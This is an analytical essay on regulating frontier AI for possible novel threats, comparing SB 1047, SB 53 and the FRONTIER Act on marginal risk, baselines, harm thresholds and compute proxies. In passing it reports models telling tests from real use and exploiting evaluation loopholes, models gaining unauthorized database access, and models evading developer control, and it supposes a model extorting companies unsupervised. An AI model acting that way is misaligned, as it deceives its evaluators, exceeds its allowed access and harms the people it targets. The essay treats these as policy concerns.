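# Can the new threats that advanced AI might create justify regulating it now?

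## What does it mean to regulate AI for threats it might create?

In August 2024 the California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) to regulate the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. One of the bill's findings, or stated reasons for acting, was that people might use future AI "to create novel threats to public safety and security", including weapons of mass destruction and weapons for cyberattack. The governor vetoed the bill, but three states, including California, have since passed milder laws on such models, and members of Congress have proposed stronger ones, all partly on the ground that the models could make some catastrophe possible.

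The finding by itself is hard to deny because it is so heavily hedged. In AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy of the bill in an online archive of AI policy documents, the danger concerns "future development" and arises only if AI is "not properly subject to human controls", and even then AI "may" have "the potential" to create such threats. The dispute was over the binding duties that the legislature based on this finding. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training a large model, test the model before releasing it, pay for a yearly outside audit, and hold the model back if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant roughly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

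Opponents thought the possibility of harm was too weak a reason for the bill. NetChoice (2024), a trade association, wrote with seven other groups that the harms were "entirely theoretical", since nobody had ever misused such a model to cause mass casualties. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, argued in a letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) that the bill favored hypothetical dangers over demonstrable ones such as discrimination and misinformation. Lofgren wrote that it had no "sound evidentiary basis" because developers did not yet have standardized tests to determine whether a model could cause a critical harm.

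State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, rejected the word "hypothetical". In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) called the risks "severe and very tangible" and cited reports that current models were rapidly approaching a dangerous level of skill in building biological weapons. Since the models had not yet reached that level, much of his evidence was a forecast. Other supporters also looked ahead. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, wrote of severe risks from "the next generation of AI". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) said even more plainly, in an analysis favoring the bill, that it targeted "AI models so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

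### Models, capabilities, risks and harms

Part of the disagreement comes from people using different words for different things, and the words need some explaining.

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers train a model by running it on enormous quantities of text, images and computer code and adjusting the weights little by little until the outputs improve. A foundation model is one trained broadly enough to serve many purposes, such as drafting letters, translating contracts and writing software. Other companies can build products on it or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Which models qualify changes every few months, so readers can check a statement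 about "frontier models" only if they know its date.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations and a computing cost above $100 million. The bill also defines a "computing cluster" as a group of linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of exactly that size would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum, and longer in practice because chips run well below that speed.

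A capability is something a model can do if someone tries to make it, whether or not anyone has yet used it that way. An early draft of SB 1047, as summarized by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, centered on this idea. It defined a "hazardous capability" as a model's capacity to enable harms, such as a mass-casualty weapon, in a way that would be significantly harder without the model. The draft included capabilities that would appear only after fine-tuning, so a model could have a hazardous capability that no user had ever seen.

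Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. It depends partly on a model's capabilities, but also on who has access to the model, what they want, what safeguards the developer has added, and how well the likely targets can defend themselves. For example, the ability to write a working attack on a power grid's software is a capability. The chance that someone obtains such an attack from the model, launches it and succeeds is part of the risk, and the resulting blackout is the harm. A very capable model may pose little risk if it runs on an isolated computer, and years without a blackout do not show that the model could not help to cause one.

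Distinguishing harm from capability makes the 2024 exchange look less like a contradiction. The NetChoice letter was about harm and Wiener's reply was mostly about capability, so both could be right. Lofgren's complaint about missing tests is more serious because the distinction doesn't resolve it. If nobody can measure a capability reliably, nobody can say much about the risk either.

The bill used all three ideas. Developers had to assess whether a model was "reasonably capable" of causing critical harm, and they could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. In the version that the Assembly committee analyzed in June 2024, courts could award damages or order a full shutdown only in response to actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

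### Three meanings of a legitimate basis

Whether possible threats are a legitimate basis for regulation depends on at least three questions. Does the legislature have the legal power to make the rule under the constitution and any higher law? Is the evidence good enough to act on? Would the rule do more good than harm, counting what it costs and what it displaces?

Governor Gavin Newsom answered all of these questions in his veto message, but he did not take the same side on each. On power, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's supporters that California has a role in regulating the national-security side of AI, and might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. On evidence, he sided with the critics and asked for a law built on "empirical evidence and science". On effects, he feared that the bill would create a false sense of security, among other things. But he did not ask for proof of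 harm, and wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". Someone can think the evidence for a particular bill is too weak without thinking that only a disaster would make it strong enough.

Someone can accept that AI poses serious risks and still oppose a bill meant to address them. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a legal researcher who works on serious AI risks, judged it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. Bullock still thought that Congress should not pass it as written, because it would override state laws on AI development for three years, including many that have nothing to do with catastrophes. Bullock accepted that the danger was real and objected only to the bill's effects.

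The legal basis for regulating AI can also be weak. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock accepts that the security concern behind the order may have been justified, but describes the legal authorities as "potentially legally questionable" because their drafters had nothing like AI models in mind.

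The Illinois law requires frontier developers to hire outside auditors, and Bullock does not dispute the state's power to do so or its reasons. But each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, and the state has no explicit authority to write detailed rules for the audits. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble.

A critic can show that a bill would hurt small developers without disproving the danger it is meant to address. Even if supporters prove that the danger is real, the bill might not reduce it.

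### Three objects of regulation

"AI" in these debates can mean systems in quite different states of existence and of knowledge.

When an AI system already exists and people have seen what it can do, lawmakers can base a law about it on test results. The best-known case is Anthropic's Mythos. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, international and company rules by the think tank CSIS, attributes the White House's new interest in reviewing models before release to Mythos's reported skill at finding software vulnerabilities.

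Other systems exist, but nobody outside the developer, and perhaps nobody at all, knows whether they have the capability in question. Every new model is in this position between the end of its training and the end of its testing. Some remain in it longer because the tests are poor or the developer discloses little. Bullock gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies with California's current law by publishing a bare-bones account of how it handles risk. The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 partly addresses this lack of knowledge. It directs three federal agencies to build classified tests of cyber capability and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, an analysis by the law firm McDermott.

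Systems that do not exist yet were the main concern of SB 1047 in 2024. The Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth of the compute needed to fall under the bill. Such systems are a concern again in the SAFE AI Act, a draft from late 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced AI, hold companies to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. They think this amounts to a power to ban fully automated AI research.

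A single statute can cover all of these, and SB 1047 addressed them in order as a model was developed. Before training, when the model did not yet exist, the developer had to secure its computers, prepare a way to shut the model down and write the safety protocol. Before release, when the model existed but its capabilities might be unknown, the developer had to test it and record the results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. If the developer then found an unreasonable risk of critical harm, it could not release the model.

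People use the word "might" for both of the last two kinds of system, which makes them easy to confuse. "This model might help someone build a weapon" can express uncertainty about an existing system, which testing can in principle reduce. It can also be a prediction about a system that nobody has made. No test can settle such a prediction beforehand, so a legislature can only judge how good the forecast is, or wait. I think much of the impatience on each side of the debate comes from mistaking one of these claims for the other.

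### From SB 1047 to the bills of December 2026

- February 7, 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047, which passes the Senate on May 21 and the Assembly on August 28, by the record in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).
- September 29, 2024: Newsom vetoes it.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, also by Wiener, which CSIS describes as taking a much lighter approach.
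- December 19, 2025: New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports; CIO Dive gives January 1, 2027, as the date it takes effect.
- April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos and restricts its release.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs the executive order, which encourages developers to give the government early access to models but, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out, does not require it.
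- July 6, 2026: Governor JB Pritzker signs the Illinois law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, according to Carson (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.
- July 23, 2026: Obernolte, Trahan and others propose the FRONTIER Act, with audits and incident reports for the largest developers, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) sets out.
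- July 23, 2026: A separate House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
- September 2026: Senators discuss a "duty of care" for AI developers, which Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) explains as a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.
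- October 2026: The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee publishes a framework on "catastrophic" AI risks, and a House Democrat a draft on developers' liability, both covered in Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.
- November 19, 2026: Three House members publish the outline of what becomes the SAFE AI Act, in Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).
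- Early December 2026: The SAFE AI Act draft and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act join a revised FRONTIER Act; Hashim and colleagues note that all three would let the government block dangerous models.

The meaning of "present capabilities" changed over the period this list covers. In June 2024 the Assembly committee asked whether GPT-4, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, could cause a critical harm, and answered "Possible, but unlikely". Critics who called the dangers theoretical that summer were talking about models of that generation. Mythos had not yet been built. By November 2026, earlier hypothetical risks had become "serious, documented concerns", according to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out SB 53. They cite models that found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to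 outside databases. An argument from 2024 that AI cannot do such things is now out of date, whatever its merits then. But both examples concern software, while the weapons the California legislature named first were biological, chemical and nuclear.

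## What makes a threat novel, and how can a statute say so?

Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons are older than AI, and so are attacks on computers. The "novel threats" in SB 1047's findings were therefore mostly new ways to cause familiar disasters. A novel threat is best understood here as a danger that would not exist, or would be much harder to bring about, without advanced AI. "Much harder" is the difficult part to write into law, because a statute has to define how much harder, and compared with what, in words a court can apply.

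### Senses of novelty

A threat can be novel because the weapon is new. A model might design a pathogen that no laboratory has made and that existing vaccines do not stop. More often the weapon is old but becomes available to more people, as it would if a model could coach a small group through work that once took a state weapons program. A known attack can also become a different problem when it grows in scale or speed, as when one person uses AI agents to break into thousands of networks in the time a skilled team once needed for one. Finally, the model itself may cause harm that no person intended, for example by stealing money or escaping its developer's control.

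Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, wants regulators to concentrate on dangers like these. In The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, he separates "capability leaps", which let attackers do things that were "previously impossible or impractical", from intensifications of familiar problems. He classes AI-designed pathogens and self-directing cyberattacks as leaps, and deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings) as an intensification that he thinks existing law can handle with modest changes. Frazier admits that some cases are borderline. AI can infer a pregnancy from shopping records or a chronic illness from search queries, and reasonable people might call that either a leap or an intensification.

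The problem extends beyond borderline cases. "Impossible" marks a difference in kind, but "impractical", wider access and greater scale all mark differences of degree, and most weapons clauses in AI bills concern those. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) instead distinguishes dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, from dangers that AI creates, such as a system that goes rogue. For dangers that AI only makes worse, the paper usually recommends limiting the increase that AI causes rather than the total risk.

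### Measuring what a model adds

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with other tools and public information. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out six steps for assessing it. The steps were designed for open models, whose weights anyone can download, but they suit any model. An analyst first names a specific threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The next two steps establish how much of the risk exists without the model and how well existing defenses cope with it. The fourth step is to look for evidence that the model adds to the risk. A model that repeats information already on Wikipedia about a pathogen, for instance, adds little. The last two steps are to ask how easily defenders could adapt and to write down the uncertainties and assumptions.

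Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ten groups a year try to make a particular weapon and each has a 2% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years on average. If a model raises each group's chance to 5%, the expected number rises to 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 a year, or one every two years. The marginal risk is the difference, 0.3 successes a year. If the groups succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success in a given year rises from about 18% to about 40%.

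The model accounts for only 0.3 of the 0.5, since 0.2 was there already. But the danger has more than doubled, even though 95% of attempts still fail.

The rise from 2% to 5% is the uplift, the improvement in a person's ability to complete the task with the model's help. A model can also add risk by prompting more attempts. If news of its abilities tempts ten more groups to try, twenty attempts at 5% would yield 1.0 expected successes a year. A laboratory trial that compared people with and without the model would not detect those extra attempts. Defenders can also reduce the expected number of successes. If suppliers of biological materials screened their customers better and cut each group's chance from 5% to 3%, ten attempts would yield 0.3 expected successes, only 0.1 above the starting point.

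The baseline risk matters too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* advises stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A model that raised the chance of success from 0.02% to 0.05% would have the same proportional effect as the one above but add only 0.003 successes a year.

Kapoor and colleagues applied their six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete, meaning not wrong but insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk. In their own trial analyses, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI as well. They judged it considerable for sexualized fake images of real people, because users could tune open models to depict a specific person and non-experts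 could then use the result. Frazier would class the fake images as a familiar harm, yet their marginal risk was the better documented of the two. The finding on software flaws dates from February 2024, however, and explicitly assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders. Models that find and exploit unknown flaws have since put that assumption in doubt.

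Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework cannot weigh a model's benefits against its risks or account for "unknown unknowns", the risks that nobody yet understands at all. They set aside scenarios of AI takeover as speculative. The framework therefore works well for wider access and greater scale, badly for a new kind of weapon, and hardly at all for a model's own misconduct. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has the same gap. It estimates the risk without AI from historical frequencies, past cases and expert review, and then estimates what AI adds. Loss-of-control scenarios cannot happen without AI, so the method has no baseline to start from and all of the risk is marginal risk.

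### Compared with what?

The example supplied the 2%, but in practice an analyst has to choose it, and different developers make different choices. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found developers comparing their models with human performance, the world at some earlier date, their own previous model and competitors' models.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a threat counts as novel. Suppose six companies release models one after another, and each model raises a group's chance of success by half a percentage point over the last. Measured against the previous model, each adds 10 × 0.005 = 0.05 expected successes a year, which a regulator might well tolerate. Together, the six models raise expected successes from 0.2 to 0.5 a year. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI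 Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the same process and reports that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about whether the baseline is the world before modern AI or the world that already contains it.

Some developers already plan to use the later baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, reports that some companies' frameworks let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that companies that include their competitors' expected models in the baseline may each behave recklessly, partly because they expect the others to. Open models make the problem worse because nobody can withdraw them after release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open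 release against the one before.

There is still a case for the later baseline. If anyone can already get the same help from a free model, holding back one more model prevents little harm, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the added risk of such a release as minimal. A company deciding whether to release one model needs to know what that release would change, but a legislature deciding whether to regulate the industry needs to know what all the releases have changed together, so it needs a baseline from before they began. The evidence is thin for both purposes because, according to the same framework, most current evaluations still do not compare models systematically with any such baseline.

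### Four statutory definitions

Anyone who drafts a statute on dangerous models has to settle these questions, whether or not the statute uses the term "marginal risk". Four American texts show how much the answers can vary.

Two of the texts are versions of SB 1047. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) summarizes the bill as it stood in March 2024, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) gives the April wording, which has the same central clause. AGORA's archive has the final version. Counsel Stack, a legal research site, reproduces the definitions from SB 53, the milder law that California did enact. The fourth text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as introduced in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee.

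| | SB 1047, spring 2024 | SB 1047, final | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central term | Hazardous capability | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Help with CBRN weapons | Harm "significantly more difficult" without a covered model | Harm "materially enabled" by the model | "Expert-level assistance" | Assistance "not publicly available" |
| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure | On critical infrastructure, by the model or on its precise instructions | By the model without meaningful human oversight | As in SB 53, plus help with a "cyber weapon" |
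| Size of harm | Mass casualties (CBRN) or $500 million (other listed harms) | Mass casualties; for listed non-CBRN harms, also $500 million | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | As in SB 53 |
| Must it be a single incident? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Catch-all for comparable harms | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Separate public-information exclusion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

(CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

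The central term changed from what a model can do, to the harm it might cause, to the risk of that harm. An earlier version of SB 53 still defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, but the legislature merged that definition into "catastrophic risk", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The law now refers to capabilities mainly where it requires large developers to describe the thresholds they have chosen for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

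#### Public information

The phrase "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model" is close to a definition of marginal risk. On its natural reading, the baseline includes everything short of a covered model, even smaller AI models. The final version of SB 1047 dropped the phrase and instead excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in sources other than a covered model.

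One commenter on *Guide to SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this "a pretty low bar", since an ordinary person is not good at writing viruses. The commenter feared that the bill would make useful coding models effectively illegal. The objection is reasonable, because the bill could treat help as new even if any competent programmer could have supplied it. But a legislature worried about more people gaining access to existing weapons would want to compare the model's help with what an ordinary person could do, because the people gaining access are not competent programmers.

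SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act exclude information that is available "in a substantially similar form" somewhere other than in a foundation model. No foundation model counts as a source, so a developer cannot excuse its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. For information, at least, the baseline is therefore the world before such models, and the six companies in the example could not exceed it in small steps.

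The FRONTIER Act leaves a gap, though. Its weapons clause covers "assistance that is not publicly available" but does not repeat the words about foundation models. If another company's free model already gave everyone the same help, a developer could argue that the clause did not apply because the assistance was publicly available. A court might reject that argument by reading the clause together with the exclusion, but adding a few words to the bill would remove the doubt.

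The exclusions all concern information, but a model can also give other kinds of help. A published paper may explain how to grow a microbe without explaining why one person's attempt went wrong. Kapoor and colleagues note that access to information may not be a major barrier to a biological attack. The exclusions would probably cover a model that only retrieves papers, but they might not cover one that diagnoses a failed experiment.

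#### Size, single incidents and the catch-all

A statute that covered every novel harm would include many small ones, so the drafters set a minimum size. SB 1047 does not specify how many deaths count as "mass casualties", while SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The Assembly committee notes that a fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. Thresholds like these are arbitrary for cases close to the line, but they give developers a defined outcome to model, though developers must still estimate the size of an event that has not occurred.

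SB 53 counts only deaths and losses that arise from "a single incident". SB 1047 was looser. Its April draft allowed for "multiple related incidents" of cyberattack, and the final bill allowed for a series of attacks. At the federal level, the mid-2026 draft of the Great American AI Act lacked the single-incident rule, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act includes the rule. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the two federal bills as part of the same legislative effort.

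The rule keeps a law about catastrophes from covering everyday fraud, but it also excludes many AI attacks that are novel because of their scale. A model that can commit a thousand thefts at once is dangerous because of the total loss, even if each theft is small. How much the rule excludes depends largely on what counts as an "incident", and neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act defines that word separately. A court could treat a coordinated campaign as one incident or as a thousand.

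SB 1047's catch-all covered other grave harms "of comparable severity" to the ones it listed. Of all the clauses in the four texts, it is the best suited to a new kind of weapon, because a legislature cannot list what nobody has thought of. But a developer cannot design a test for an unnamed harm, and could have violated SB 1047 by releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act cover only the harms they list. The broadest item on their lists is a model "evading" the control of its developer or user, which applies whatever the model does next, provided the resulting harm is large enough.

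### One model, four results

The differences are easiest to see with a single invented model. Assume that it is large enough, and its developer rich enough, for every text to apply, and that tests point to the following abilities:

- **Laboratory coaching.** The model can help a trained biologist correct mistakes in making a known pathogen. Its advice is as good as a competent technician's, though not an expert's, and does not appear in any publication. An attack could kill hundreds of people.
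- **Attack code.** The model writes code that a person could use to do $1.3 billion of damage to a city's water system.
- **Extortion.** Working without supervision, the model could extort $20 million from each of 60 companies, or $1.2 billion in all.
- **Sabotage plan.** The model can plan the destruction of a dam with ordinary explosives, for people who would carry out the plan themselves. Two hundred people could die.

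| | SB 1047, spring 2024 | SB 1047, final | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory coaching | Covered if the difference is "significant" | Covered | Probably not covered | Covered, unless a rival's public model gives the same help |
| Attack code | Covered if the attack would be much harder without it | Covered if the code counts as "precise instructions" | Not covered | Covered |
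| Extortion | Covered | Covered | Not covered, unless the 60 cases are one incident | Not covered, unless the 60 cases are one incident |
| Sabotage plan | Covered if the plan would be much harder without it | Probably covered by the catch-all | Not covered | Not covered |

SB 53, California's actual law, has the narrowest definition, for reasons that have little to do with the size of the harm. It doesn't cover the coaching because it requires "expert-level" assistance. It doesn't cover the attack code because it mentions cyberattacks only under conduct with no meaningful human oversight, and here a person runs the attack. The FRONTIER Act would cover the attack code because it adds cyber weapons to the weapons clause. It still wouldn't cover an attack that cost $700 million and seriously hurt no one, which SB 1047 could have covered.

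Under the spring draft of SB 1047, a court considering the coaching would have had to decide whether a weapon is "significantly more difficult" to make without the model if the model raises a group's chance of success from 2% to 5%. Success is two and a half times as likely with the model, but at least 95% of attempts fail either way. A statute could specify how large the increase must be, as a multiple or in percentage points, but none of those discussed here does.

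The word "significantly" causes the opposite trouble in the extortion case. A crime that a system commits on its own could not have happened without the system, so it passes the test automatically. The outcome then depends on how much supervision the system had. The final SB 1047 required only "limited" oversight, while SB 53 requires "no meaningful" oversight, so a system whose operator glanced at its work once a week might meet the first standard but not the second. Apart from cyberattacks, SB 53 also covers such conduct only if it would be murder, assault, extortion or theft had a human done it, which leaves out arson.

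A model with all these abilities might therefore pose no "catastrophic risk" under California law. Its developer would still have to publish a safety framework, because that duty depends on the size of the model and the company, but the framework would not have to address these dangers. A narrow definition matters less under SB 53 than it would have under SB 1047, where the definition helped decide whether a developer could release a model. The Assembly committee stresses that SB 53 sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

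### How sure must anyone be?

Qualifiers in the texts set how likely a harm has to be, because a definition of harm does not. Changing a qualifier can matter as much as changing the list of weapons.

The spring draft of SB 1047 was the strictest. A developer could avoid the main duties only by making a "positive safety determination", which required it to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. It also had to leave a margin for safety and consider what outside experts might get the model to do by training it further.

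The final bill used "reasonably capable" as the test for the assessment before release but did not define it. Read naturally, the phrase excludes far-fetched scenarios but doesn't require that anyone be likely to use the capability. The duty not to release was narrower. It applied only to an "unreasonable risk", so a developer could have released a capable model with strong safeguards.

The FRONTIER Act sets out a similar test for its auditors. Under the bill, a developer's precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose each success in the earlier example kills 500 people. The model then adds 0.3 × 500 = 150 expected deaths a year. If it also speeds up medical research enough to save 1,000 lives a year, it passes, although its developer could hardly have made a positive safety determination under the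 spring draft of SB 1047. Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical work when uncertainty is high and important harms are hard to quantify. In this example, it would be easy to underestimate the 0.3 by a factor of ten, which would reverse the result.

SB 53 concerns a "foreseeable and material" risk. A risk is foreseeable if a careful developer could anticipate how the harm might come about, and material if it is big enough to matter to a decision, so it can be both without being likely. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, was stricter. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and those activities a "substantial factor" in it. In the example, the chance of at least one successful attack is 40% in one year and 64% over two. If a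 court took "probable" to mean more likely than not, an attack would count as probable over two years but not over one. Under SB 53, the risk would very likely qualify from the start.

"Imminent" is the most demanding qualifier in ordinary speech, meaning that something is about to happen. Lawmakers use it as a condition for stronger or faster action. Wiener's August 2024 amendments limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk or threat, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a serious safety incident, but 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

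The FRONTIER Act defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which weakens the word "imminent" because the risk must be close but the harm need not be. A model released today could pose a present risk of an attack five years from now. Read literally, the definition makes almost any catastrophic risk from an existing model imminent. If the sponsors meant that the disaster must be close, they should say so, especially as emergency powers may depend on the term.

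### Definitions without agreed tests

All this wording works only if someone can find out whether a model meets it. Khan (2026) doubts that anyone can yet. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan reviewed an OpenAI proposal for a federal law and found that its main duties relied on measurements that do not exist. There is no accepted measure of loss of control or of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Evaluators have no agreed methods even for cyber and CBRN capabilities.

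OpenAI's plan was for CAISI, the federal evaluation body, to develop the methods later with the companies. Khan replies that whoever defines the benchmark for self-improvement decides what counts as dangerous, so a neutral statute built on the industry's benchmarks is "in effect, an industry regime". Khan also does not expect the definitions to be settled quickly. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the government still had not settled the definition of an incident that companies must report.

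Mature industries are far ahead of AI in defining acceptable risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite a US aviation standard under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers have no comparable standard. Most use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk. These thresholds show that a harm is possible but often leave out who might attempt it and what would stop them. Testing is also getting harder. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

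But legislators do not usually wait for measurements like aviation's. American regulators licensed pilots and inspected aircraft for decades before they had a figure per flight hour. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047 cites a much older and more general rule, under which people are responsible for injuries they cause by a "want of ordinary care or skill". Courts apply this rule without a measurement of care, by asking what a careful person would have done with the knowledge available at the time, and the standard becomes stricter as knowledge improves. Khan, criticizing OpenAI's proposal for tying liability to the severity of harm, points out that other liability regimes typically depend on a standard of care such as negligence. The legislature's findings in SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), rely on a standard of care too, calling for due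 care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

An outsider can also judge how careful a developer is without an agreed test for the danger itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes among its criteria whether a company has published a model of how each kind of harm could come about, broken down into discrete, measurable steps. The FRONTIER Act similarly relies on licensed private auditors, so Congress would not have to choose a test that might be useless within a year. Each applicant for a license must propose its own benchmarks and methods and explain how they will keep pace with the technology, and the government must revoke the license if new technology makes the methods obsolete. Khan's worry about who writes the benchmarks would remain, although the bill requires the auditors to be independent of the industry.

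The argument from ordinary care is limited because a negligence case usually comes after an injury, when a court knows what went wrong and can ask whether a careful person would have prevented it. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to decide before release whether the risk was unreasonable, with no accident to examine and few settled practices to compare with its own. The lack of tests is therefore a much stronger objection to a ban that depends on finding a dangerous capability than to a duty to look for one, keep records and protect the model from theft. A developer can look carefully with imperfect tools, but it cannot reliably obey a ban if competent evaluators disagree about whether the capability is there.

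The lack of tests also helps explain why legislators don't regulate only dangerous models. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, another LessWrong post, says the bill was intended to do this but calls precise targeting "non-trivial". A developer can calculate a model's training compute in advance, but may not know whether the model is dangerous until after training and testing it, if then.

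## How should a law decide which AI models it covers?

Nobody can identify the dangerous models in advance, so legislators use a proxy that is easier to observe and tends to go with dangerous capability, such as the amount of computing used to build a model or the size of the company that built it. Laws often rely on proxies. Speed limits, for example, apply even to people who can drive safely at 90 miles an hour, because speed is easier to measure than driving skill.

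Any proxy for a model's danger will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. The legal research institute LawAI still defends thresholds in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), its comments on a draft state report on frontier AI. It argues that thresholds are a way to keep a policy narrow and proportionate. Without one, rules meant for a handful of companies would apply to every university laboratory that trains a general-purpose model.

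SB 53 contains a sensible list of criteria for choosing a stand-in for a model's danger. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year. It must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, how complicated it is to work this out, and whether anyone other than the developer can check the answer. A stand-in also has to track the danger reasonably closely, and the ones that track it best tend to do badly on the department's criteria.

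### Training compute

Most American proposals start from training compute. For the main training run of a language model the usual approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A parameter is one of the numbers that make up a model's weights. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token during training. Processing the token takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

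For a model with a trillion (10^12) parameters that learns from 15 trillion (1.5 × 10^13) tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the 10^26 threshold in the American bills. Training on two trillion more tokens would put the model over it. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those the formula counts only the parameters in use. If this model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training would need only 9 × 10^24 operations.

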